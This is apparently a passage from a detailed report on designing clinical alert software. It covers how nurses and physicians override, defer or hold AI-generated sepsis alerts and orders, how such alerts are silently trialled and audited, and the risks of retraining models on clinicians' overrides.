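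Software can detect routine doses from barcode scans, and nurses could mark themselves busy for tasks it can't detect, such as a difficult talk with a family. Even if a nurse marks herself busy for two hours or forgets to switch her status back, the software should hold ordinary alerts for no more than 40 minutes, then show them to her or pass them to the colleague she has named.

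## Building the controls to override, defer and stop

A nurse can respond to an alert only with the buttons it offers. If none of them fits, she will probably pick whichever one closes the window, and the log will record a decision she didn't make.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how primary care physicians at 15 American clinics used such buttons. A rule-based alert popped up when a physician opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure, and it came with a drug order and a blood test already ticked. The physician had to accept the alert, choose "remind me next visit", or override it and pick a reason.

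### 1,243 kidney-disease alerts

The alert fired 1,243 times in a year. Physicians overrode it 59.6% of the time and deferred it 14.6% of the time.

| Response | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| Override: will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Override: will review chart | 188 |
| Override: will discuss with patient | 179 |
| Override: will order different dose | 11 |
| Override: other | 81 |
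| Deferral: remind me next visit | 182 |

The first three reasons account for 650 of the 742 overrides, and each describes something the physician wanted to do before deciding. Physicians could defer the alert only until the next visit, so one who wanted five minutes to retake the blood pressure had to override it. If the stated reasons are accurate, physicians postponed about two-thirds of the alerts and rejected or changed the advice in at most 7%. Some may have picked a polite reason just to close the window, so the true share of rejections could be higher.

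The physicians also typed 98 comments. Several gave facts that should have prevented the alert, such as "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the recommended type of drug had once made the patient's tissues swell dangerously. Others wrote "Not PCP" (the patient had a different primary care physician) or "home BP excellent", and one typed only "x". The alert's timing also annoyed physicians. One wrote "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (BPA is the record system's name for this kind of alert).

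Physicians could defer without giving a reason, and Samal and colleagues suspect that some did so to get around the alert. In 18 of the 182 deferrals, the physician deferred again at the next visit, sometimes for several visits in a row.

Accepting the alert wasn't final either, because it put the orders in a basket where the physician still had to sign them. Physicians placed the blood test in 28.2% of alerts but signed only about a third of those orders, so roughly 9% of alerts led directly to a signed test. Yet the alert worked in the trial that produced these figures. Physicians who saw it ordered the recommended care for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% among physicians who didn't, and their patients' blood pressure improved more. Many apparently took the advice but ordered the treatment in their own way.

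These physicians were treating a long-term disease, in which a week's delay matters little. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert has much less time, but she too may want to take another measurement before deciding, so she needs a button to defer the decision.

### Answers for a sepsis alert

In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) treat accepting, overriding and deferring as the only responses to AI advice, and as mutually exclusive. That may be good enough for their test of a mental health program on simulated psychologists. It doesn't suit a nurse who accepts that a patient may be septic but refuses the fluids. The software should let her respond first to the assessment of the patient, and then to each treatment separately.

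Designers may forget to include "already being treated" among the answers to the question about the patient. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026) surveyed trainee doctors at Penn State's hospital in Hershey, Pennsylvania, about a rule-based sepsis pop-up. The doctors could record that the patient had a non-infectious cause, had just had surgery or was going onto comfort care, but not that treatment was already under way. Of the 67 who found the sepsis tools unhelpful, 46 complained of alerts about patients already on treatment, and 23 asked for that option. Only 92 of 673 trainees answered the survey, and those annoyed by the alerts may have been more likely to reply, but the menu lacked the option regardless of who replied.

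The Hershey screen also didn't show what each answer would do. Recording a reason silenced the alert for a time, but 36 of the 80 trainees who knew the alert were unaware of the options for silencing it. A doctor could therefore silence the alert without meaning to, or put up with repeats that one click would have stopped.

A set of answers for ordinary alerts on the example ward might look like this. The times are invented, except for the 40-minute deferral limit worked out earlier.

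| Answer | What the software does | When the alert returns |
|---|---|---|
| Checking now | Opens the vital signs form | After 10 minutes, if nobody has entered a new set |
| Remind me in 5, 10 or 20 minutes | Leaves an icon beside the patient's name | At the chosen time, within the 40-minute limit |
| Already being treated | Shows the current treatment for her to confirm | If the patient gets worse |
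| Checked, no new concern | Requires new vital signs and a reason | After 4 hours, or sooner if the patient gets worse |
| Not my patient | Sends the alert to the nurse she names | After 2 minutes, if that nurse hasn't accepted it |

Each button should have a short label that describes its effect, such as "quiet for 4 hours unless worse". The wording "no new concern" lets the nurse answer without making a diagnosis.

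### A short list of reasons

The physicians in the kidney study had five reasons to choose from, and "other" accounted for only 11% of overrides, so five is probably enough for nurses too. The reasons for "checked, no new concern" could be a known cause that isn't infection, a wrong or old measurement, numbers that are normal for this patient, a plan for comfort care only, and "other".

A reason for an override is worth collecting if it leads to some action. Selecting "Wrong or old measurement" should mark the value as bad so that the model stops using it. Selecting "Comfort care only" should notify the physician, who can confirm the plan and turn off the alerts permanently. "Normal for this patient" should be reviewed at the next handoff, since a fast pulse that was normal yesterday may not be normal today.

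Typing a comment should be optional, because a busy nurse who is forced to write something may just type "x", as the physician in the kidney study did. The comment box should still be there, because a hospital can learn more precisely what is wrong with its alert from a comment like "angioedema to ACE!" than from a menu choice.

### Timers and repeat alerts

The deferral limit should run from when the alert first arrives, however many times the nurse defers it. Suppose the limit is 40 minutes and an alert arrives at 10:00. If she defers it at 10:05 for 20 minutes, it returns at 10:25, and the software should then let her defer it for at most 15 more minutes. If each deferral restarted the 40 minutes, she could put the alert off all day, as some physicians in the kidney study did from one visit to the next.

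After an override, the alert should not repeat unless the patient's condition changes. The best baseline for measuring change is the score at the time of the override. Suppose a nurse overrides an alert at a score of 34, and the rule is that a rise of 10 points brings it back. If the score climbs by 4 points an hour, it reaches 46 after three hours and the alert returns. Software that compared each score only with the previous one would detect only 4-point rises and would not repeat the alert. Measuring from the override also prevents repeated alerts when a score hovers around the threshold and crosses it several times an hour.

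Some new findings, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90, new confusion or a high lactate, should bring the alert back whatever the score. Other changes in the record shouldn't count. If a nurse responds to an alert by getting blood cultures ordered, and the model treats that order as a sign of infection, the nurse's response will set off another alert. A Duke physician complained about calls that came after he ordered blood cultures, which suggests that this happens.

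An alert that fires only after new data are entered won't fire if nobody enters any. So an override should set a time for the next vital signs, and the software should remind the nurse if they haven't been entered by then.

An icon can mark the patient while an ordinary alert is deferred. All the studies of passive prescribing alerts in the review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* had positive results, but none was a randomised trial. When the time limit expires, the alert should therefore interrupt the nurse, which is harder to miss than an icon. If she doesn't answer within two minutes, it should go to the colleague she has named or, failing that, the charge nurse, and then to the physician.

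An alert should go to one person at a time. At Hershey, about a third of the trainees who knew the alert heard about it from nurses as well as from their own pop-ups. The software should record a transfer only when the new person accepts it, then clear the alert from everyone else's screen. The message should include what has already happened, for example "deferred twice, no vital signs since 09:40", so that the charge nurse can see why she is getting it without opening the chart.

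### Vetoing each kind of order

An AI system may suggest an order, draft one, trigger one under a standing protocol, or put one into effect without a signature. How a clinician vetoes the order, and what happens if the clinician does nothing, are different in each case.

| Kind of AI-generated order | What a veto consists of | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion on screen | Ignoring it | Nothing happens |
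| Draft awaiting signature | The prescriber declines to sign | The draft stays in the record |
| Order under a standing protocol | The nurse declines to carry it out | The order stays active for the next nurse |
| Order already in effect | Someone stops it | The test or treatment goes ahead |

Ignoring a suggestion needs no control at all, though a button for reporting a bad one would help whoever maintains the system.

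Prescribers sometimes sign draft orders by mistake, so requiring a signature isn't enough to make drafts safe. Samal and colleagues reviewed eight drug orders from the kidney alert that physicians had later cancelled as errors. Patients had noticed four of the errors. One patient wrote that losartan, a blood pressure drug, was on their medication list although they had never taken it, and the physician replied that there might have been a misunderstanding. The alert's drug orders were ticked by default. A safer draft would start unticked and disappear if the prescriber declined it or left it unsigned for a few hours. Nurses can't stop a draft by refusing to sign it, because the prescriber is the one who signs, but they should be able to attach a warning that the prescriber sees before signing.

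When a nurse refuses an order under a standing protocol, her refusal has to change the order's status. If she just doesn't give IV fluids, for example, the order stays active, and a colleague may hang the bag while she is on break. She needs a "hold" button that shows everyone her name, the time and the reason.

Stopping a treatment that is already running takes two actions, because cancelling the order on a computer doesn't stop the pump. The record often doesn't match what is happening at the bedside. For *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions?* (2025), Zhang, Mosier and Subbian watched nine intensive care teams for 35 hours. Once, a senior physician went into a room and found that the patient wasn't getting a medicine shown in the record. Another time, a patient was on a ventilator with no order for it. The nurse should stop the pump first and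 then cancel the order, and the screen should prompt the nurse to confirm both steps.

Some treatments are dangerous to stop suddenly. If a patient depends on a drug infusion to keep his blood pressure up, turning it off could kill him. For such drugs, the stop control should call for help while the infusion continues. The hospital's pharmacists should decide in advance which drugs to handle this way.

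Every order that takes effect without a signature should also show the name and phone number of a clinician who is responsible for it, so the nurse knows whom to call. In California, hospitals may have to avoid such orders once the state's ban on AI doing licensed work alone takes effect.

### Asking first or telling afterwards

A hospital can require nurses to get a physician's permission before overriding an output, or let them override it and notify the physician afterwards. Nobody seems to have compared the two rules in practice, but we can work out where each causes harm.

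Suppose a patient is receiving 2.1 litres of fluid over an hour, or 35 millilitres a minute, and the nurse thinks it should be stopped. If she needs permission and the physician takes ten minutes to answer, the patient gets another 350 millilitres. If she may stop the fluid before calling, the patient gets none of that. But if she is wrong, a patient who needs fluid goes without it until the physician corrects her.

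A nurse who thinks a treatment should stop can ask a physician first, or stop it and tell the physician afterwards. Asking first causes an average harm of q × a × t₁, where q is the chance that the nurse is right, a is the harm per minute of continuing a treatment that should stop, and t₁ is the time the physician takes to answer. Telling the physician afterwards causes an average harm of (1 − q) × b × t₂, where b is the harm per minute of withholding a treatment that should continue, and t₂ is the time the physician takes to review the nurse's decision.

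In an invented example, unwanted fluid does three times as much harm per minute as missing fluid, and a physician answers a nurse's request in ten minutes. The physician takes an hour to review a notice that the nurse has already acted, because such a notice is easier to put off. Acting first and telling the physician afterwards is then better than asking first only if the nurse is right more than two times in three. If a timer forces the physician to review the decision within ten minutes, acting first is better whenever the nurse is right more than one time in four. This is why a nurse's right to act first needs a deadline for the physician's review.

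The same calculation supports requiring nurses to ask first about low-risk tests. A needless blood draw does so little harm that a nurse would have to be right nearly every time to justify acting alone. When a treatment hasn't started and won't start until the physician answers, requiring permission delays it no more than letting the nurse act alone. The difference is that requiring permission guarantees a second opinion but discourages nurses who dread making the call.

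That second opinion has limits, because the physician on the phone hasn't seen the patient and may agree by reflex. The answer may also take a while, as Duke's remote nurses found. The teams that Zhang and colleagues watched entered simple orders during morning rounds but tended to leave complicated ones until later. A physician will therefore probably answer a request sooner if it takes one tap than if it requires a new set of orders.

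### Hard stops and soft stops

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define a hard stop as an alert that prevents an action altogether, or allows it only if a third party overrides the block. A soft stop leaves the decision with the user. According to the review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, users usually only have to acknowledge a soft stop, though many soft stops also require a reason.

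Hospitals use the terms "hard stop" and "soft stop" loosely. Samal and colleagues call the kidney alert a hard stop because physicians had to answer it, and UCLA's tip sheet for nurses uses the term in much the same way. Under the stricter definition, both alerts are soft stops because the clinician can refuse the advice without anyone's help. A hospital should find out which definition a vendor is using before it agrees to a hard stop.

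The best-known trial of a hard stop concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how their team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, almost all of them resident physicians, to two groups. In one group, anyone who ordered the two drugs together got a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need", and the order didn't go through. To get past the stop, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was for preventing a type of pneumonia. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as before.

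With the block, clinicians gave up on the order within ten minutes in 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the other group. But four patients in the blocked group didn't get a drug they needed on time. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Another waited three days for the antibiotic, and the fourth, who was critically ill, was not given it to prevent infection. The review board stopped the trial after about six months. Penn Medicine reports that the delays harmed none of the four.

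The same board had at first doubted whether the trial was ethical, because its members were so sure the block would help that they didn't want to deny it to the other group.

The alerts in the blocked group concerned 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delay serious enough to worry the board. The trial's measure of success could also hide such cases, because it counted an abandoned order as a success even if the patient needed the drug. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that nobody checked how many bleeds the block prevented, so it may still have done more good than harm. The block's effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined.

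Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, he gives the example of a hard stop that blocks an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Few decisions about sepsis are that clear. A hard stop that kept a nurse from closing an alert until she gave fluids would be indefensible, because fluids are dangerous for some patients.

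A soft stop that requires a written reason can also change what clinicians do. A randomised trial in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles included 248 clinicians who were prescribing antibiotics for coughs, colds and other infections that antibiotics don't help. Some had to type a justification into the patient's record each time. Over 18 months, their rate of needless prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. The rate also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% among clinicians who were only taught the guidelines, so the written justification accounts for about 7 percentage points of the drop. The smaller pilot trial *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reported a similar fall, from 24.7% to 5.2%, but couldn't attribute it to justifications or to anything else it tested.

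In the larger trial, clinicians had to do the extra typing when they wanted to give an unnecessary drug. A sepsis alert that requires a reason only for overrides would instead put the extra work on nurses who want to do less. When four alerts in five are false, a nurse would have to justify every correct override but could draw blood unnecessarily without giving a reason. The software should require a reason before whichever choice could do more harm, which for a dialysis patient is starting the fluids.

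### A patient on dialysis

The specification below applies these rules to a patient like Adam Hart's. No trial has tested it. The times and limits are invented, and a hospital's own kidney and sepsis specialists would have to set the real ones.

A 70-kilogram man arrived on the example ward overnight from another hospital. He is on dialysis, but the record doesn't yet show it. At 09:58 his nurse enters a blood pressure of 84 over 50 and a pulse of 118. The sepsis score jumps, and a standing protocol calls for blood tests and 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram, or 2,100 millilitres. Because his blood pressure is low, the alert interrupts at once.

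| Time | What appears | What the person does | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Nurse's phone and screen: "Bed 12. BP 84/50, pulse 118 at 09:58. Possible sepsis. See patient now." | Nurse presses "Going" | No answer by 10:02: charge nurse. None by 10:04: rapid response team |
| 10:03 | Bedside screen with a row for blood tests and a row for fluids, neither ticked, and the line "Monitoring continues" | Nurse sees a dialysis catheter, chooses "Draw" for the tests and "Don't give" for the fluids | Fluids row still blank at 10:10: software calls the physician |
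| 10:04 | "Why not?" with five reasons | Nurse presses "On dialysis" | Fluid order changes to "held" |
| 10:04 | Physician's phone: "Bed 12. BP 84/50, possible sepsis. Fluids held: on dialysis. Come to bedside now." | Physician presses "Coming" | No answer by 10:07, or not at the bedside by 10:14: rapid response team |
| 10:05 | Nurse's screen: "Fluids held. Physician coming. Vital signs every 5 minutes." | Nurse repeats the vital signs | A set 2 minutes late: charge nurse |
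| 10:12 | Physician's screen: "Keep held", "Give a smaller amount" or "Give full amount", with a draft antibiotic order | Physician examines him, orders 250 millilitres and signs for antibiotics | New vital signs as soon as the 250 millilitres are in |
| 10:40 | Lactate result, sent to both | Physician reviews the plan | No review by 10:50: rapid response team |

The nurse can call the rapid response team at any point without waiting for a timer. If the fluids row is still blank at 10:10 and the physician does not reach the bedside within the next ten minutes, the team gets the call at 10:20.

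The screen at 10:03 has no button for turning off the monitoring, because the nurse has refused only a treatment. The man's blood tests go ahead, and the antibiotics don't have to wait until the disagreement about fluids is settled. The log should record an accepted alert and a declined order. A single override entry would make it look as though she had dismissed a warning about a man in danger.

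If the nurse had pressed "Give" for the fluids, the software would have asked one more question: "Dialysis, heart failure or fluid on the lungs?" If she had answered yes, it would have held the order and called the physician. The question takes a few seconds for every patient, and a tired nurse may press "no" without looking, but it comes at the last moment when anyone can easily catch the mistake.

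Once the order is held, only a physician can release it. This hard stop protects the nurse from a charge nurse who insists on the protocol, but it could also keep treatment from a patient who needs it, as the block in Philadelphia did. Some dialysis patients with sepsis do need fluid, so the physician has to come to the bedside within ten minutes and can release any amount with one press, without phoning anyone.

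Suppose the nurse is mistaken and the catheter is there for some other treatment. The physician finds out at 10:12 and gives the full amount, so the man has gone eight minutes without fluids he needed. If the nurse had instead followed the protocol and given him fluids he should not have had, he would have received about 280 millilitres by then, at 35 millilitres a minute, with the rest still running.

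The alert should stay quiet about the fluids unless something changes, because asking the nurse again every hour would only wear her down. It should return at once, to her and to the physician, if his systolic pressure drops below 80, his lactate comes back above 4, he becomes confused, or he needs more oxygen. The new message should begin with the hold: "Fluids held at 10:04, on dialysis. Lactate now 4.6." Otherwise, a physician called from home at 3 a.m. might routinely order the 2,100 millilitres.

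The physician's screen should also prompt the physician to say whether the man is on dialysis and, if so, add that to his record. The next sepsis alert about him will then leave the fluids row to the physician from the start, and the night nurse won't have to notice the catheter herself.

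## Checking whether the arrangement works

A hospital should first run a new sepsis alert silently to measure how often it is right. It should then switch the alert on for a few wards, because only live use shows how nurses respond, and audit it for as long as nurses see it.

### Running the alert silently

During a silent run, the software logs the alerts it would have sent but doesn't show them to staff. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent run. The infants' ages and the side of the blocked kidney differed from those in the development data, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

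Hospitals have no standard procedure for silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in how researchers run them. At the Boston hospital where Khan and Schnipper did their interviews, a clinical lead said that silent data collection usually took a few weeks and sometimes a month.

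A month of data is about enough for the example ward, which would log 360 alerts in that time. If 72 are correct, the share of correct alerts is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 24%. The break-even wait is then between 33 and 50 minutes, so a 40-minute deferral limit is reasonable. With only two weeks of data, the range would be 30 to 54 minutes.

The hospital can test its timing rules in the same month. For each silent alert, the software should record its estimate of what the nurse is doing and when her next breakpoint comes. If a third of the alerts would have reached 40 minutes without a breakpoint, the hospital can change the rule before it affects anyone. Someone also needs to watch a few shifts to check whether the software is correct.

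The silent run is also the best time to measure how often the alert is right. Once nurses respond to alerts, early treatment may stop a patient from getting worse, and a correct alert will then look false. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns of feedback loops like this.

The drawback is that nobody on the ward sees the 72 true alerts. A hospital can defend withholding them while it doesn't know whether the alert works, because patients still get their usual care. Reviewers should wait some days before reading the charts, because anyone who saw a silent alert while the patient was still in danger would have to tell the ward.

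### Switching it on a few wards at a time

*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for SCREEN, a trial on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Its rule-based alert fired when a patient had at least two of three signs: low blood pressure, fast breathing and an altered mental state. The alert ran silently on every ward for two months. The hospitals then planned to switch it on for five more wards every two months, in random order. Researchers could compare wards that had the alert with wards still waiting for it, and each ward before and after the alert was switched on.

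The results show that such a comparison can be hard to interpret. According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days on wards with the alert and 3.1% on wards without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and time periods, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert. The adjustment matters so much because more wards had the alert later in the trial, which ran through the COVID-19 pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the group without it.

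The trial also found possible harms. Even after adjustment, patients in the alert group were more likely to need a cardiac arrest team, to start dialysis or similar treatment, and to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. A hospital that measured only how quickly patients got treatment would have missed these.

Nurses on the wards in the silent group acknowledged 12% of the alerts, although they weren't supposed to see any. Some of this probably happened because patients moved between wards. A hospital should therefore expect some mixing between its test wards and the rest, especially if nurses also move. It should choose the test wards at random, because the staff on wards that volunteer are likely to be the keenest.

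### Testing the timing

No published trial appears to have randomly varied when an AI alert reached a nurse. Dziadzko, Harrison and colleagues (2016) came fairly close in *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*. They randomised sepsis alerts to reach intensive care clinicians by pager, through the record system or on a phone or tablet, and timed the responses. They did not test which moment was best for delivering an alert.

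A trial of alert timing could use the method of *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, which tested alerts to prescribers about patients with kidney injury. The record system randomly assigned patients to a pop-up or to a silent alert that it only logged. On the example ward, the software could randomly show each ordinary alert at once or hold it until the next breakpoint. The trial would exclude the class of alerts that interrupts at once.

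Such a trial could measure delays fairly easily, but drug errors would be much harder to measure. Based on the Sydney study, one interruption would raise the clinical error rate from about 25% of administrations to about 28%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, observers would have to watch about 3,000 administrations in each group. Even if all 12 of the ward's daily alerts arrived while nurses were giving drugs, observing both groups would take 500 days, so the trial would need many wards.

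Randomising individual alerts also can't show whether better timing reduces alert fatigue, since the same nurses would get both the better-timed alerts and the others. Researchers would have to randomise whole wards to test that.

### Six measures for a live alert

After launch, a hospital can track most of these measures from its records, but each one can look good for the wrong reason.

| Measure | What it can hide | What to check as well |
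|---|---|---|
| Time from alert to assessment, by phase of shift | A nurse may click before anyone has seen the patient | Time to the next set of vital signs |
| Drug administrations interrupted by alerts | Barcode scans miss interruptions while she prepares the drug | Direct observation of a few rounds |
| Deferrals that reach the limit | Nurses may override alerts to avoid the timer | Overrides made within seconds |
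| Alerts without an owner after handoff | The day nurse may accept an alert without reading it | Whether she then assesses the patient |
| True alerts overridden | Some accepted alerts may still lead to late treatment | Time to treatment for all true alerts |
| Harm from wrong alerts that staff followed | The log shows only an accepted alert | Charts of patients whose alerts staff accepted |

Averages over the whole day are particularly misleading because they can hide delays at handoff. About 20 of the month's 360 alerts would arrive in the two daily handoff periods. If nurses assessed those patients an hour after the alert and all the others after ten minutes, the overall average would be under 13 minutes.

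Even when few deferrals expire, clinicians may still be handling the same alerts repeatedly. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that health care providers who postponed an alert about smoking saved no time compared with those who completed it, partly because the alert fired again. It suggests lengthening the interval between repeats or limiting them to two or three. The hospital should count how many times each alert appears before someone resolves it.

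Harm from following a wrong alert is the easiest to overlook, because managers tend to see agreement with the system as a good sign. Reviewers can look for large infusions given to patients with kidney or heart failure, and for antibiotics that doctors stopped after finding no infection.

All six measures start from an alert, so they miss patients who deteriorated without one. To find those patients, the hospital has to list every case of sepsis and every unplanned transfer to intensive care, then check whether the system had flagged each patient.

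### An audit of the example ward

In a month of 360 alerts, nurses on the example ward override 270, or 75%. The silent run suggests that about 72 of the 360 are true. To estimate how many of those 72 the nurses overrode, reviewers draw 90 of the 270 overrides at random and check what happened to the patients. At 20 minutes a chart, this takes 30 hours.

Nine of the 90 alerts were true. If the same 10% rate holds for all 270 overrides, nurses dismissed about 27 true alerts, or 37.5% of the 72.

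A sample of 90 leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for the 10% runs from about 5% to 18%, which means between 14 and 48 true alerts overridden, or 19% to 67% of the 72. (The interval is slightly too wide, because the reviewers checked a third of all the overrides.)

The hospital can still conclude that its nurses are doing better than chance. If they had overridden 75% of alerts at random, they would have dismissed about 54 true ones, which is above the top of the interval. About 45 of the 90 alerts they acted on were true, or 50%, compared with 20% of all alerts. If the hospital made them act on every alert, they would respond to 243 more false alarms to catch the other 27 patients.

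But 27 patients a month is too many to ignore, and they would not have shown up in the usual figures. Nurses were right in 90% of their overrides and acted on 25% of alerts. An information systems employee told Khan and Schnipper that an alert accepted even 20% of the time was "a really good BPA".

The reviewers should also check the 90 alerts that nurses acted on, because 72 is only an estimate. If only 30 of those 90 were true, the month's total of true alerts would be 57, and nurses would have dismissed 47% of them.

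The hospital should decide what to change based on the nine charts. Suppose that in five of them the nurse took new vital signs, found them still abnormal and chose "normal for this patient". The software could show the patient's readings from previous days next to that answer, and repeat the alert after one hour instead of four. Suppose that in three more, the alert came just before the end of a shift and the vital signs were copied from an earlier set. In those cases, the incoming nurse should take a new set at handoff. If the ninth patient showed nothing unusual until hours later, no change to the rules would have helped.

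Five charts are weak evidence of a pattern. Next month, the reviewers could read every override with the reason "normal for this patient", alongside a new random sample. A drop from nine true alerts to five in that sample could easily be chance, so the hospital shouldn't treat it as an improvement yet. Three months of data at the original rate would narrow the interval to between 26% and 53% of true alerts.

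### Finding the alerts that have gone wrong

An audit like this covers one alert, and a large hospital has hundreds. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mayo Clinic decided which ones to examine. The clinic had about 1,500 interruptive alerts in the first half of 2023, not counting those for drug interactions and allergies, and 11 of them produced nearly half of all overrides.

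The team plotted how often each of the 11 alerts fired and looked for points where the daily number at least doubled or halved. Eight alerts were stable and three had risen sharply. A panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff reviewed the graphs and discussed why each alert existed and why people overrode it. When the panel couldn't explain an alert, the team interviewed the people who had built it and those who received it.

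One alert that the panel couldn't explain warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the infection. It rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to make up almost 10% of overridden alerts. Technical staff found no fault in its logic. The team learned from interviews that Mayo had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, which changed the precautions staff were taking. The alert was also originally a tool for infection control administrators, and bedside nurses thought that checking for mismatches was outside their role. The team recommended sending it silently to the administrators.

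The alerts that fired at a steady rate were no better. One prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, and staff overrode it 98% of the roughly 141,000 times it fired. It fired for old diagnoses such as depression, whatever the patient had come to hospital for. A search for sudden changes in firing rate would not have found it.

Al Wahsh and colleagues studied rule-based alerts and gave no figures on whether their changes helped nurses or patients. Their method also starts from overrides, so it can't find an alert that staff follow when they shouldn't. The method should still suit AI alerts, which can change without anyone editing them. If a ward starts admitting sicker patients or a laboratory changes its equipment, the number of alerts may double overnight.

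### Training the model on overrides

Some developers want AI systems to learn from overrides directly. Singh and colleagues propose treating each override as a comparison in which, for this patient, the clinician preferred one action to the one the system recommended. In their model, the chance that a clinician prefers action A to recommendation R is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(A − R))),

where A and R stand for the value of each action and β is higher for more skilled clinicians. If A is better by 1 unit, a clinician with a β of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. The system therefore learns more from a skilled clinician's override.

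How developers should use an override to improve the system also depends on why the clinician made it. If she knew facts that the model lacked, they should add those facts to its inputs. If she disagreed on the same facts, they should reconsider the recommendation. They should discard overrides made for lack of time. But clinicians don't label their overrides by reason, so software has to infer the likely reason from patterns in their behaviour.

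Retraining a model on hasty overrides could be dangerous. If the example ward retrained its model as though all 270 overridden alerts were false, the training data would mislabel 27 deteriorating patients as fine. If many of those overrides came at handoff and the model uses the time of day, it could learn that patients flagged at 7 a.m. are rarely septic. It would then send fewer alerts at that hour, nurses would override fewer, and the ward's figures would improve while more septic patients went unnoticed.

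The mistake would also be hard to undo, because nobody can override an alert that never appears. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem and suggest occasionally bringing back suppressed recommendations to test them.

Giving more weight to skilled clinicians is also difficult because the system estimates a clinician's skill from how well its current model predicts her choices. A nurse who refuses to give fluids because she has seen a dialysis catheter that isn't in the record would look unskilled, even though she was right. Singh and colleagues would check the trained model against patients' outcomes, which should catch some of these errors. But they designed the method for long-term illnesses, where a clinician makes similar decisions about the same patients for months, and a nurse who gets one sepsis alert per shift provides far less data.

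For a sepsis alert, it would be safer to train the model on what happened to the patients than on overrides, and to use the overrides to choose which charts to review. Speed alone can't identify a hasty override, because a nurse who responds in three seconds may not have read the alert, or she may have just left the patient's bedside.

### Reviewing overrides without punishing nurses

The software should remove the nurse's name, which reviewers don't need, and show them the chart as it stood when she answered the alert. They do need to know what happened to the patient, but only after they have recorded whether her decision was reasonable given what she could have known. A reviewer who already knows that the patient went into shock will find warning signs in almost any chart.

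Managers should see only totals for groups large enough that no one can be identified. Clej and colleagues likewise kept their survey answers anonymous and summarized them by unit. Reporting only totals would also help a hospital comply with the federal bill's limits on sharing override data, if the bill passes.

A manager would learn very little from individual figures anyway. A nurse who works 13 shifts a month gets about 13 alerts, of which two or three are true. If she overrides one true alert and a colleague overrides two, the difference is almost certainly due to chance.

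Sometimes only the nurse can explain what happened. A colleague outside her line of management could pass her the reviewers' question without identifying her to them, and she should be free not to answer. The reviewers could usefully ask what would have made the right decision easier.

Before the alert goes live, the hospital should promise staff in writing that any investigation of harm will start with the patient's chart, as it would if there had been no alert, and that nobody will search the override log for someone to blame. No hospital can promise to overlook a nurse who makes up vital signs.

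### When to retune or withdraw an alert

Hospitals rarely seem to retire alerts. At the Boston hospital, the information systems employee admitted that staff had "probably slacked a bit" on reviews after launch. At Mayo, nobody was clearly responsible for an alert once it was in use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models, so the conditions below are judgments, and their values are invented for the example ward. The hospital should set its own values before launch and name an owner for each alert.

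| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Daily alerts double or halve for a week | The owner investigates within two days |
| Under 10% of alerts are true for two months | Retune the model or raise the threshold |
| Under 3% of alerts are true for two months | Stop interrupting nurses and move the alerts to the list |
| Nurses override over a third of true alerts for three months | Change the timing, the wording or the answers |
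| An alert leads to treatment that seriously harms a patient | Suspend the linked orders that day, but keep the alert |
| After a year, patients get treatment no sooner than on wards without the alert | Withdraw it |
| The owner leaves and nobody takes over within 30 days | Return the alert to silent running |

The 3% figure comes from the break-even formula. With C at 8 and h at 1, an alert that is right 3.3% of the time can wait 240 minutes, which is how often the charge nurse reads the list. An alert that is right less often than that isn't worth an interruption.

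After the hospital withdraws an alert, the software should keep logging it silently so that reviewers can count the true alerts nurses no longer see. The hospital also has to tell nurses which day the alert will stop, because some will have come to rely on it and may be checking patients less often.

A retuned alert needs another silent run, and a new deferral limit if the share of true alerts has changed.
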